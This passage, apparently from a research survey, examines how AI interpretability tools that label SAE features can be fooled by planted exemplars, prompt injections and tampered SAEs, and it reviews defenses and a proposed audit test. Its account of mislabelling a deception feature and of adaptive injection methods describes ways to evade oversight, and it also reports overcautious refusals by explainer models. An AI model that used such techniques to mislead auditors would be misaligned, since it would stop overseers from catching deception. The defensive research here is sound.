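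Web text that auditors collect themselves still contains strangers' writing, so auditors also need to know each passage's source and collection date. The date may be more useful, because nobody can tune a passage against a model and an SAE that don't exist yet. An old corpus gives less protection against a developer, who can read it before training the target model, and none against stray instructions addressed to any AI. It also lacks recent topics.

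Removing near-duplicates would stop an attacker who pastes one passage into hundreds of pages. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does a basic version of this as routine cleaning, discarding exemplars that differ only in capitals and spacing and keeping up to 12 for each feature. Copies reworded by a language model would survive this step. Looser matching would catch some of them but also remove genuine evidence. For example, a feature for license notices is active on text that is nearly the same every time.

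Auditors could also label each feature twice, using a different corpus each time, and compare the labels. If the corpora are independent and an attacker has a 15 percent chance of getting a planted passage shown to the explainer from each one, the chance of succeeding with both is about 2 percent. But many public corpora draw on the same web archive, so a single planted page could end up in both.

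Labels can also disagree without tampering, as nearly half did when Ramaswamy and colleagues switched datasets. If SAE labels disagreed that often and an attacker had falsified one in a thousand, the comparison would flag about 490 of every 1,000 features, and only one of those would be the attacker's. This makes it useless for screening a whole dictionary, but practical for the few features that an audit depends on, since someone can check each disagreement in a few minutes. Agreement between the labels doesn't rule out an attack, because planted training data could have changed the feature itself, and then both corpora would give the same misleading picture.

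### Choosing the exemplars

Sampling across activation levels mainly hinders attackers who plant misleading evidence about common features, and it makes some labels vaguer. Auditors could make the method slightly more effective by keeping their random sample private, because an attacker who tests planted text on the public pipeline would then not know which other passages will appear beside it.

Another proposal is to limit the number of exemplars from each source. If the pipeline accepts at most one passage per website, an attacker needs 20 websites to fill half of 40 places. This would hinder someone who owns one site or has bought a few expired domains. It would not stop an attacker who posts comments on many other people's sites, or an injected instruction that needs only one place. It would also remove most of the evidence for features that are active on only a few sites, such as a feature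 for one forum's formatting. A pipeline could instead keep the passages and alert a person when most of them share a source.

### Separating instructions from exemplars

Once a planted instruction is in the prompt, the usual defense is to mark the exemplars as data. Tags and warnings worked well in Akdemir and Levy's résumé tests. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) also deletes anything resembling the tags from the untrusted text before wrapping it. This would have blocked the passage that caused GPT-3.5's arithmetic grader to treat an answer as ending early. None of the attacks on Barach's 104 synthetic documents succeeded against the full defense. However, the screener was a simple program written to ignore text between the tags, so the test gives no evidence that a language model would ignore it too.

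Language models often don't respect the separation between instructions and data. Ye and colleagues found that real user messages placed inside tool tags still registered as user messages. Researchers have therefore begun training models to respect the separation. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, which adds a new type of message for untrusted data. The training examples are ordinary tasks with an instruction from a different task inserted into the data, and the model learns to prefer the answer to the real task. The method works only if the software can identify the untrusted text. A labeling pipeline can always do this because the exemplars are the untrusted text.

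Let $x$ be a clean input, $x'$ the same input with an injection, $y_w$ the answer that does the real task and $y_l$ the answer that obeys the injection. Training compares the new model $\pi_\theta$ with the original model $\pi_0$ through a margin

$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x')}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x')} - \log\frac{\pi_0(y_w \mid r)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid r)}\right]$$

and minimizes $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant. The loss shrinks as $m$ grows. In an earlier defense called Meta-SecAlign, the reference input $r$ is the injected input $x'$. Chen and colleagues replace it with the clean input $x$.

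For example, suppose the original model prefers the obedient answer by 100 to 1 with the injection present, and the correct answer by 100 to 1 without it. A new model that finds both answers equally likely has a margin of $+4.6\beta$ under the old rule, because it has already improved on a very bad reference. Under the new rule its margin is $-4.6\beta$, so training keeps pushing it toward the correct answer.

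The other change is to train on stronger attacks. For each training example, one language model proposes eight injections and another scores how well they work on the current version of the model being trained. This repeats for 30 rounds, and training uses the best of the 240 injections. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Qwen3.6-27B, an open model.

| Test | No defense | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO with stronger attacks |
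|---|---|---|---|
| General tasks, fixed injections | 98.9 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| General tasks, up to 800 adaptive attempts | 100 | 93.7 | 13.3 |
| Agent tasks, fixed injections | 26.9 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Agent tasks, up to 800 adaptive attempts | 81.3 | 78.8 | 8.8 |
| Agent tasks, injections close to the real task | 58.8 | 55.1 | 12.3 |

Meta-SecAlign stopped nearly all fixed injections but was barely better than no defense against an attacker who could revise each attempt. *SecOPD* (2026), which presents a related method for models that reason before answering, also argues that testing with fixed templates overestimates robustness.

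The tests in the bottom row are the most relevant to feature labels. In one, the model had to diagnose a patient, and the injection was an instruction to give a plausible but wrong diagnosis. The Meta-SecAlign model followed the instruction, and the SecPO model gave the correct diagnosis. An instruction to give a feature a plausible but wrong label has the same form.

SecPO didn't noticeably reduce the model's ability on ordinary tasks. Training took seven hours on eight high-end GPUs, using injections that Chen and colleagues had already generated for a smaller model and have since released. In the adaptive agent test, SecPO raised the average cost of a successful attack from about $6 to $35. That increase would matter to someone trying to corrupt thousands of labels, but hardly to a developer trying to hide one embarrassing feature.

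An explainer trained this way might mislabel some features. Chen and colleagues trained their model to leave injected content out of its answer entirely, which they distinguish from processing an instruction as data when the task requires it, as labeling sometimes does. If a feature is active on attempts to manipulate AI systems, an explainer that skips every instruction in the exemplars will describe only the surrounding text. Models can also become too cautious. On one set of agent tasks without attacks, Claude Opus 5 completed 70 percent and GPT-5.5 completed 83 percent, and many of the failures were refusals. An explainer that refused to read passages about manipulation would leave some of the most important features unlabeled.

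### Misleading examples that contain no instruction

Separation does not help when the planted text contains no instruction. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight defenses, mostly on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Its adaptive attack rewrites an injection in ten styles, then revises the versions that fail, making them subtler if the defense caught them and more forceful if the model ignored them. In another test, on general-knowledge questions, the planted text only asserted a wrong answer. The table shows percentages for four of the defenses. The false-information column covers one set of questions, and the other columns average 13 datasets.

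| Defense | Score on clean tasks | Plain instruction succeeds | Adaptive instruction succeeds | False information succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 56 | 99 | 81 |
| PISanitizer (cleans the text) | 74 | 11 | 86 | 67 |
| SecAlign++ (trains the model) | 58 | 4 | 21 | 58 |
| PIGuard (detects injections) | 72 | 27 | 79 | 81 |
| Attention Tracker (detects injections) | 15 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Attention Tracker resisted every attack because it rejected most inputs, including harmless ones. Among the defenses that left the model usable, SecAlign++ worked best against injected instructions, but attacks that used false information still succeeded more than half the time. PIGuard had no effect on false-information attacks, presumably because they contained no command for it to detect.

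These results come from question answering, and labeling is probably harder to protect. A wrong answer may contradict other documents or what the model already knows, whereas the poker passages in the earlier example are all true and the explainer is supposed to describe them. Barach cites a study of real résumés which found that invented qualifications can work more reliably than hidden instructions, because many screening systems extract facts into fields before scoring. Chen and colleagues leave misleading information without instructions as an open problem. An explainer's defense against it has to come from the corpus and the sampling.

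### What a fixed output format prevents

An explainer doesn't need to browse, run code or send messages, so a pipeline can deny it all tools and accept only a short label in a fixed format. These restrictions have almost no downside, and they limit what an explainer that follows planted instructions can do. Without tools it can't leak files, and the 15-token limit that Meng and colleagues use leaves little room for a hidden note to the scorer like the one Lermen and Kvapil wrote by hand.

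Checks in ordinary software can be much more reliable than a model's own judgment. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks on nine setups in which a model had to keep secrets. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code that checked each response let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

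That filter had an advantage over a labeling pipeline because the secrets it had to find were known in advance. The label "Bluffing in card games" is short and properly formatted, and it may be exactly right for some other feature. Software could reject it only by checking it against what the feature really responds to, and if that were already known, the explainer would be unnecessary. A fixed format therefore prevents unwanted actions but not false labels.

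A very strict output format could make things worse by leaving the explainer no way to report that the exemplars look odd. One proposal is to add a yes-or-no field for whether any passage addresses the reader or contains commands. An explainer that obeyed a planted instruction might also fill in this field falsely, so it would be better to have a separate model fill it in.

### Labeling a feature without any text

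If the exemplars are the weak point, an explainer could do without them. Meng and colleagues do this by training a language model to name a feature from its direction alone. The prompt is the same for every feature. At one layer of the model, they add the feature's decoder direction $v$ to the model's internal state $h$ at four token positions:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar n\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

where $\bar n$ is the average length of those states and $\alpha$ is 0.2. The layers above learn to turn the result into a label. The training data consists of up to 48,000 features with labels from Neuronpedia.

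The best version used Google's Gemma 3 27B. Another model judged that this version's labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52 percent of ordinary test features and for 80 percent of an easier group from the part of the dictionary that the SAE's training favors. Agreement was lower at other layers and with smaller models, falling to about 5 percent at one layer of the smallest model. The judging was also lenient, since "directly associated" concepts counted as agreement. "Bluffing" might well have been accepted as a match for "deception".

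With this approach, the explainer sees no web text when it labels a feature, so neither planted text nor a lopsided sample can mislead it at that stage. Both can still affect it through its training labels, which other explainers wrote from exemplars. When Meng and colleagues checked 200 features from one SAE by hand, only 23 had both a coherent pattern and an accurate Neuronpedia label.

They therefore had a language model filter the labels before training, but the filter would not remove a label produced by a successful poisoning attack, because it keeps any label that fits a consistent set of exemplars. For example, the label "bluffing in card games" would easily pass if the exemplars were forty poker passages. The filter also reads the exemplars, so an instruction planted in them could reach it.

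Even so, one false label among 48,000 probably has very little effect on the model, which might still label the deception feature correctly from its resemblance to related directions. An attacker would have to falsify many related labels consistently. Nobody has tested this, but it should be much harder than filling forty places for one feature.

An auditor may not need so many labels. With only 1,500 training features, agreement was 36 percent on ordinary features and 74 percent on the easier group. A small team could check 1,500 labels by hand and train an explainer on only those. The trained explainer also worked on a different SAE for the same layer without further training, so the team would not have to repeat the work for every SAE. The explainer's labels would often be wrong, but not for reasons an outsider controls.

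### Whether activation readers escape the text

Activation oracles and NLAs also receive no passages, but they read activations that contain much of the passage that produced them. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) call the resulting problem *text inversion* in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. The oracle reconstructs nearby words from the activation and answers from those words, as anyone with the text could. More than half of its training examples ask for nearby words, which encourages this.

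In one test for text inversion, a target model received either a complete problem or one with key information missing. Its reasoning on both versions naturally contained 54 of the same fragments, such as "That means we only need to". Because the words were identical, the oracle could distinguish the two cases only by using the target's internal state. It gave the same answer for both in 53 of the 54 pairs and never identified what was missing.

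An explainer can also answer from its own knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) examined two earlier methods, one of which trains a language model to answer questions about activations. On a standard test with Llama 3.1 8B, the trained method scored 0.64, and the same model got the same score when it received only the text.

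The researchers then taught target models facts about invented people. When the facts matched the stereotypes associated with a name, the trained reader gave the right country 72 percent of the time. It was right 3 percent of the time when they shuffled the facts, and never when the names and countries were completely invented. In the reverse experiment, the reader had learned the invented biographies but the target had not. The reader still gave the biographies' answers 12 to 45 percent of the time. These answers cannot have come from the target, though some were probably lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers.

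If an explainer relies on text inversion, reconstructing the input text from the model's activations, an attacker can plant words in the input that end up in the description. Whoever supplied the explainer's training data can also influence the description when the explainer answers from its own knowledge.

Traces of a planted instruction evidently survive well past the text that contained it. In *PRISM* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026), a reader receives activations from the target's answer, but not from the prompt, and lists the instructions the target is following, which can include ones an attacker injected. On a scale where 1 is a complete list with nothing invented, the reader averaged 0.74, against 0.53 for the best earlier method. Part of its score may come from the wording of the answer.

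An explainer helps the auditor if it reports an injected instruction without obeying it, for example by writing "the text orders the reader to call this harmless." *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* found that NLA explanations mentioned an injection 13 to 66 times as often at tokens inside the injected text as at other tokens. The danger is that an auditing agent could read such an explanation and follow the order in it.

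Text inversion also does not fully explain the NLA's output. In the same study's secret-word test, the models received identical prompts that contained none of the words. The NLA still named a model's own word at 12 to 25 percent of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8 percent, a difference that must have come from the activations.

Better training helps a little. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trained an oracle on questions about reasoning that the target had not yet written, so that nearby text would rarely contain the answer. With several other changes, this raised the score on their benchmark from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance, but the oracle still frequently gave made-up answers. Running it ten times and keeping only answers that appeared in at least eight runs raised its accuracy on secret words from 47 to 94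 percent, but discarded four-fifths of the cases. Repetition removes random errors, but planted text would influence all ten runs.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the paper version of Jakkli and colleagues' work, recommends a simple control, which is to ask the reader model the same question without an activation. If the answer doesn't change, it came from the reader model. For text inversion, a matching control is to give the passage to an ordinary language model and ask what it would conclude. Using both controls roughly triples the compute needed for each question. They can catch answers that don't depend on the target model's internal state, but they can't catch planted text that steers the answer by changing that state.

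### Checking the SAE and the reader

All of these explainers depend on files that somebody else may have published. The publisher can sign a checkpoint by computing a short fingerprint of the file and signing that with a secret key. The auditor then verifies the signature before using the file. This takes almost no computing power and reveals whether anyone has altered or swapped the file since it was signed. It does not protect against a publisher who tampered with the SAE before signing it. An auditor worried about that would have to train a new SAE, which requires far more computing power and full access to the target.

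The comparison that Ahlers and colleagues recommend, with and without the SAE inserted, would quickly expose a backdoor as active as their basic one. A rarer cue is a different matter. If a fraction $p$ of the auditor's prompts would trigger the backdoor, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ prompts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If the SAE changes the model's behavior on one prompt in a thousand, the auditor needs to test about 3,000 prompts for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. SAEs that nobody has tampered with also change a model's behavior, sometimes badly, so a difference is only a reason to look closer. The auditor could run a second SAE from an unrelated publisher for comparison.

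SAEVerbalizer suggests another check, which remains a proposal. Labels based on exemplars depend on an SAE's encoder, whereas Meng and colleagues label its decoder directions, so the two kinds of label might disagree if somebody has tampered with the decoder. However, the changes Ahlers and colleagues made were small, and a model that agrees with the usual labels only about half the time may be too crude to detect them.

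## Ways to check a label after it is written

Most teams judge a label by its explanation score. The score is weak protection against a tampered corpus, because the test passages usually come from the same corpus as the exemplars.

### Why a false label can score well

Suppose an attacker fills the corpus with poker, so a deception feature gets the label "bluffing in card games". A grader tests this label on 100 passages where the feature is active, 90 of them poker bluffs, and 100 where it is inactive. The grader also tests the correct label, "deceiving someone", but in 20 of the poker passages it classifies the bluff as part of the game rather than deception. The auditor then writes 100 new passages and repeats the test.

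| Passages | Feature active | Active according to "bluffing in card games" | Active according to "deceiving someone" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 poker bluffs from the corpus | 90 | 90 | 70 |
| 10 other lies from the corpus | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 100 ordinary passages from the corpus | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score on the corpus** | | **0.95** | **0.90** |
| 50 fresh lies with no cards in them | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 50 fresh card games with no bluffing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
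| **Score on fresh passages** | | **0.50** | **1.00** |

The score is the average of two rates, as in fuzzing. On the corpus, the false label correctly classifies 90 percent of the active passages and all of the inactive ones, for a score of 0.95. The correct label scores 0.90, so a team that kept the higher-scoring label would keep the false one. On the fresh passages, the false label does no better than guessing.

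An auditor needs fresh passages that fit the label and others that fit a broader or neighboring idea but not the label. If all the fresh passages had been poker bluffs, the false label would have passed again, because the feature is active on them. The passages that fit the label help detect a different kind of error. If an explainer had obeyed a planted instruction and written "money", the feature would be inactive on fresh passages about money.

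*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) illustrates the same point with a neuron that is active on dogs and cats. The label "dog" has perfect precision because the neuron is active in every case the label predicts. Its recall is only 0.67 because it covers about two thirds of the cases in which the neuron is active. The label "animal" has perfect recall even though it is too broad. "Bluffing in card games" is too narrow, like "dog", but a tampered corpus that leaves out most other lies hides its poor recall.

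Some labels are too narrow even without an attack. *FADE* (2025) presents an evaluation method in which a language model writes new test text from the label. It describes a feature whose label had scored 0.77 in its makers' own evaluation, even though the feature was active on many things the label did not cover. Writing new text from a label is a good test for "money" but a poor one for "bluffing in card games", because the new text would also be about poker and could activate a feature that responds to poker in general.

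Scores can also be high for reasons unrelated to the label. Xupeng Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 stored fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia. The software that builds these tests puts an average of 3.6 marks in an inactive passage and 1.9 in an active one. A rule that ignored the label and only counted marks scored 0.969, while language models given the label scored 0.838. That rule required the number of marks in the inactive passages, but a version without this information still scored 0.902 on 500 other features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

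A score of 0.84 is hard to interpret without knowing what a rule that ignores the label would get on the same test. The language models were not necessarily counting marks, though. When Chen removed the clue, the score of one of them, a Llama model, barely changed.

The simulation score has a similar weakness. It mixes credit for finding the right passages with credit for finding the right tokens inside them, and Chen separates the two:

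$$r = r_w\sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat B)} + r_b\sqrt{B\hat B}$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation within passages, and $r_b$ is the correlation between passage averages. $B$ is the share of the variation in real activations that lies between passages, and $\hat B$ is the same share for the predictions. If a label gives only a topic, the simulator may predict one value for each whole passage. Then $\hat B = 1$, the left-hand term is zero, and the score is $r_b\sqrt{B}$. For 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, predictions based only on each passage's average activation would have scored 0.288, well above the 0.160 that GPT-4's simulator achieved with real labels. A label that named the topic of an attacker's passages could get much of that score, so auditors should report $r_w$ separately.

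Chen also recommends scoring another feature's label on the same passages. On newly cut web text, one commercial model scored 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so it was clearly using the labels. This control detects a grader that ignores the labels, but it would not catch the poker label, which would easily outscore a random label on a corpus full of poker.

### How often explainers are wrong without an attacker

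A failed check is evidence of tampering only if ordinary labels seldom fail it. For NLAs, at least, ordinary errors are very common.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues split explanations from the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA into separate claims and had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare each with the text. Claims about the theme were right more often than claims about names, and quotations and other fine details were the least reliable. For a passage on Korean royal history, the NLA got the dynasty right but named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. Reading for recurring themes, as Anthropic does, is therefore a sensible guard against random errors, but it could backfire under attack because a planted passage about poker would produce a poker theme at many tokens.

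These checks cover only claims about the text. Auditors most want claims about the model's beliefs, but nobody can look up whether those are true.

More training does not seem to reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but Lek and colleagues found in September 2026 that it rose as reconstruction improved. They retrained NLAs for three open models and tracked an index that combines unsupported claims with writing faults. The index's correlation with FVE was 0.78, 0.90 and 0.96 in the three models. In four NLAs that Anthropic had released, 76 to 93 percent of claims either contradicted the text or had no support in it. One explanation gave three different real names for a performer, and all three were wrong.

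The same explanations were still useful, since a language model that saw only an explanation picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. Lek and colleagues reduced the false claims by training the reconstructor to model the whole range of activations that fit an explanation instead of making a single best guess. This lowered the share of unsupported claims for Gemma 3 12B from 78 to 61 percent, which is still far too high for an auditor to trust any single claim.

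When error rates are this high, a false claim is almost no evidence of tampering. Suppose an attack raised the share of false claims from 80 to 85 percent. An auditor would need about 900 independent claims from the suspect NLA and another 900 from a clean one to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. An attack on a single concept would change the overall share even less.

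The reconstruction score does not help with single claims either. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, took 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and replaced each with a false alternative. If $\tilde r(z)$ is the reconstruction score for explanation $z$, and $z_{\neg c}$ is the same explanation with claim $c$ falsified, the effect of the claim is

$$\Delta\tilde r(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c})$$

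The score fell by more than 0.05 for only 2.1 percent of the claims. The figure was 1.6 percent with a threshold of 0.10 and 4.2 percent with a threshold of 0.02. These are lower bounds because the method is not very sensitive. In a control where the activation was known to contain a topic, it detected the topic only 28 percent of the time. Even so, the explanations still worked after paraphrasing but failed when Dingeto masked their content words, so the score seems to depend on the general meaning of the text. An attacker could probably falsify one important detail without noticeably changing the score.

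*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of ordinary error that other activation readers make. Given a text about a particular awards ceremony, a reader might report only that there was a ceremony, or it might invent the date and the host. When a reader answers questions directly, an auditor cannot tell whether it failed to extract a fact or lost it while answering. The paper's method uses one model to turn the activation back into text and a second to answer questions from that text alone. On Llama 3.1 8B, this method scored 0.61, against 0.49 for the best earlier method, although more than a quarter of the reconstructed texts were heavily repetitive.

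This split could help expose planted instructions, since an auditor could read the intermediate text and perhaps see the instructions there. It helps less with the model's hidden beliefs, because the training target is the input text.

### Comparing explainers and repeating the question

A second explainer can check a label, but its agreement is more informative when the two explainers use different evidence, for example when one reads exemplars and the other works from the feature's direction. If both receive the same forty poker passages, both should write a label about poker.

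Planted instructions are easier to catch by comparing labels from different explainers, even when the explainers share exemplars, because the instructions do not work on every model. In the grader experiments described earlier, attacks transferred between open models 50 to 63 percent of the time. If explainers behaved similarly, an instruction that worked on one would fail on a second 37 to 50 percent of the time, and their labels would differ. The auditor would then have to distinguish these cases from ordinary disagreements. Kim and colleagues compare three explainers and three scoring methods for each feature, and note that the scoring methods can disagree even about a single label.

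Asking one explainer the same question repeatedly measures its confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested five ways to get a confidence figure from an oracle. It used the secret-word game with 20 possible words and asked each of four oracles 6,000 questions per method. A good confidence figure should be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which AUROC measures, and should match the actual success rate. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and success rate, so 0.10 means ten percentage points.

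| Source of the confidence figure | Correct answers | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number the oracle writes when asked | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 | 0.56–0.78 |
| Probability the oracle gives to its answer | 22–43% | 0.67–0.91 | 0.04–0.26 |
| Probability of the reply "very high" | 22–43% | 0.64–0.81 | 0.07–0.43 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 | 0.06–0.18 |
| Choice from the list of 20 words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 | 0.08–0.13 |

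An oracle's stated confidence is useless for checking its answers. One of the four oracles wrote "100" nearly every time. In one pair of examples, an oracle reported complete confidence in both a right and a wrong answer, but its sampled answers agreed 75 percent of the time on the right one and 10 percent on the wrong one. Agreement among samples works reasonably well without labeled examples, and an auditor who has five secret words with known answers can tune it further.

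Forcing the oracles to choose from a list worked best. They often wrote generic words such as "secret" in free text, and the forced choice found the right word on a third to a half of those same questions. An auditor could try this on a suspicious label by asking an oracle to choose between "card games", "deception" and several unrelated topics. But the list has to contain the right answer, and an auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal cannot write such a list. Torrielli and colleagues also warn that confident wrong answers remain.

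None of these tests included an attacker. Confidence scores calibrated on clean cases show how often answers are right on clean cases, so an answer with 80 percent confidence may be wrong far more than 20 percent of the time if someone has planted text. An oracle with a blind spot from its training could also repeat the same wrong answer in all twenty samples.

### Probes for named concepts

An auditor who already knows which concepts matter can check the explainer's description with a probe, such as one trained on texts with and without deception. A probe does not follow instructions, so an attacker cannot direct it by planting an instruction in an exemplar.

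Dingeto tested how well probes catch false explanations in Pythia-160M, a very small language model. A probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.82 on an ordinary version of the model. The AUROC was 0.96 on a version trained to keep 64 chosen words easy to read from its activations. This training caused almost no measurable drop in the model's ability to predict text.

The difference between the probe's results on the two models was larger under attack. An adversary replaced a true word in each explanation with a false one, choosing the replacement that kept the reconstruction score as high as possible. This removed about 87 percent of the usual score penalty for a false word. The probe still detected the false words in the specially trained model, with an AUROC of 0.95, but its AUROC in the ordinary model fell to 0.51, which is about chance. The special training did not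 help with words outside the chosen list.

These results support using probes for a short list of important concepts, with some conditions. The developer has to do the special training, so an outside auditor cannot add it to a finished model. In Dingeto's synthetic tests, probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training, although a new mapping between the old and new activations restored them. Someone who supplies the example texts could also tamper with them, as Brown and Kvinge did with pictures of stripes. Finally, a probe shows only that a concept is present, not that the model uses it.

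### Changing the feature and watching the model

An auditor can test how the model uses a feature by changing the feature and observing what the model does. If the label "bluffing in card games" were complete, turning the feature down should affect conversations about cards and little else. If the model also became more honest with customers, the label would be wrong. The auditor writes the prompts for this test, so text planted in the probing corpus does not affect the result.

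Switching off a feature to test its label can be misleading when the model's output does not change. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives something to the other. The model has to name the person who receives it. An SAE had features that responded strongly to individual names, and switching off one of them reduced the model's preference for that name. Yet with fifteen of these features switched off at once, the model still completed 98 percent of the sentences correctly. Other parts of the activation evidently carried the same information.

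The features that responded most exclusively to one name also tended to have less effect on the answer, with a correlation of −0.56. When Munigety reworded the sentences, features could keep responding to the same names while their effect on the answer shrank. These results come from one small, old model and one simple task, so the exact figures may not generalize. But an auditor who switches off a deception feature and sees no change should not conclude that the feature is harmless.

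An NLA explanation allows a similar test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Opus 4.6 complete a rhyme, and the NLA's text suggested that it was planning to end on "rabbit". They edited the explanation so that it described a mouse instead, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. With $\Delta$ for the difference between the two reconstructed activations, they changed the model's own activation $h$ to

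$$h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. At sufficient strength the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house", but the method succeeded only about half the time. A success is good evidence that the explanation captured something the model was using. A failure could come from a wrong explanation, a poor reconstruction or the wrong layer.

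An auditor who uses an SAE for such tests should add back its reconstruction error, in case someone has tampered with the decoder, and compare the result with that of a random change of the same size.

### Whether the tools beat reading the transcript

The checks so far assume that the explainer adds something worth protecting. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested this assumption in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), using behavior that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was shown a function that returns random numbers from 2 to 11, and in 26 of 30 answers it claimed the highest was 9. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers.

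They collected many such cases and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit would change the behavior. It always saw the transcript, and sometimes it could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or SAE features up to five times. An edit counted as changing the behavior if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if it moved the rate by 15 points or less.

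None of the three tools led to better predictions than the transcript alone. This held for two target models and for predictors built on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An overnight search by Claude Fable 5 for better prompts and settings did not change the result. The tools did change predictions, improving some and worsening others. Their output usually mentioned both the cause and the behavior, but the NLA explicitly connected them for only 0.6 percent of the edits that mattered.

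This result is uncomfortable for anyone who relies on these tools, but the behaviors were mostly simple, and anyone could have found the answer by running the edit. The same kinds of tools have also helped agents investigate models with planted secrets, where an odd concept appears in the activations but nowhere in the text. However, when Karvonen and colleagues revisited four of Anthropic's published NLA case studies, including the one about answers in Russian, Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behavior.

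Anthropic's post on the study, also called *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), recommends treating causal claims from these tools as only suggestive and testing them by intervention where possible. It also notes that most case studies in system cards do not report what a reader would have concluded from the transcript alone. Comparing conclusions reached with and without the tool would also help against tampering. If an agent with an explainer calls an episode harmless and an agent without one does not, a person should review it. The transcript may also contain planted text, so agreement between the two agents is weaker evidence than disagreement.

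### A proposed test for audit teams

An audit team could test its own pipeline to measure how often tampering changes feature labels and gets past checks like these. Nobody appears to have run the protocol proposed below.

The team first needs about 300 features whose meanings it knows, both common and rare. Finding them takes the most work. Meng and colleagues' hand check found 23 usable features in 200, and at that rate the team would have to examine about 2,600. Most of the 300 can have harmless meanings, such as sarcasm or legal contracts, but some should concern deception or sabotage, in case explainers treat those topics differently. For the harmless features, a label counts as "reassuring" if an auditor searching for the true meaning would miss the feature.

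Each feature then goes through five conditions, with 40 exemplars in each.

| Condition | Content of the exemplars | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Genuine passages | Gives the ordinary error rate |
| Clean repeat | Different genuine passages | Shows how often labels change by chance |
| Neutral addition | An irrelevant sentence added to some passages | Shows whether any added text changes the label |
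| Marker instruction | A request to include a harmless marker word in the label | Measures obedience |
| Misleading exemplars | Genuine passages on one narrow topic | Measures the effect of a lopsided sample |

In the last three conditions, the team alters 1, 4, 10, 20 and then all 40 exemplars. At least three explainers should label everything, including the cheapest model the team would use in practice. That makes 17 labels per feature for each explainer, or 15,300 in all. At the price Paulo and colleagues estimated, these labels would cost about $3, or about $300 with a model a hundred times as expensive. Scoring and human review would cost more.

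Graders should compare each label with the known meaning without knowing which condition produced it, and people should review a sample of their decisions. The team also runs its normal checks on every label, including the clean ones, to find out how many false alarms they raise. It then reports three rates for each explainer and each level of tampering:

- **Changed labels:** the share whose meaning differs from the clean label, minus the same share in the clean repeat.
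- **Reassuring labels:** the share that would make an auditor miss the feature, alongside the same share in the clean condition.
- **Undetected labels:** the share of all features that got a reassuring label which also passed every check.

For example, suppose that misleading exemplars in 20 of the 40 places changed the meaning of 75 out of 300 labels (25 percent), and the clean repeat changed 30 (10 percent). The tampering would then account for about 15 percentage points. If 24 of the 75 labels were reassuring and the checks caught 18 of those, the undetected rate would be 6 out of 300, or 2 percent. If none went undetected, the team could be 95 percent confident that the true undetected rate for that kind of tampering was below about 1 percent.

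The marker word test probably overestimates how often an explainer would write a wrong label on command, since adding a word to a correct label is a smaller request. But it measures obedience without requiring a working attack.

This first round puts the altered passages directly into the prompt, so it doesn't test whether an attacker could get them selected. A second round should place them in a private copy of the corpus and let the pipeline select the exemplars. A third could give the resulting labels to an auditing agent and compare its conclusions with those of an agent that reads only transcripts. The altered passages should stay out of any public corpus, where another team's explainer might read them.
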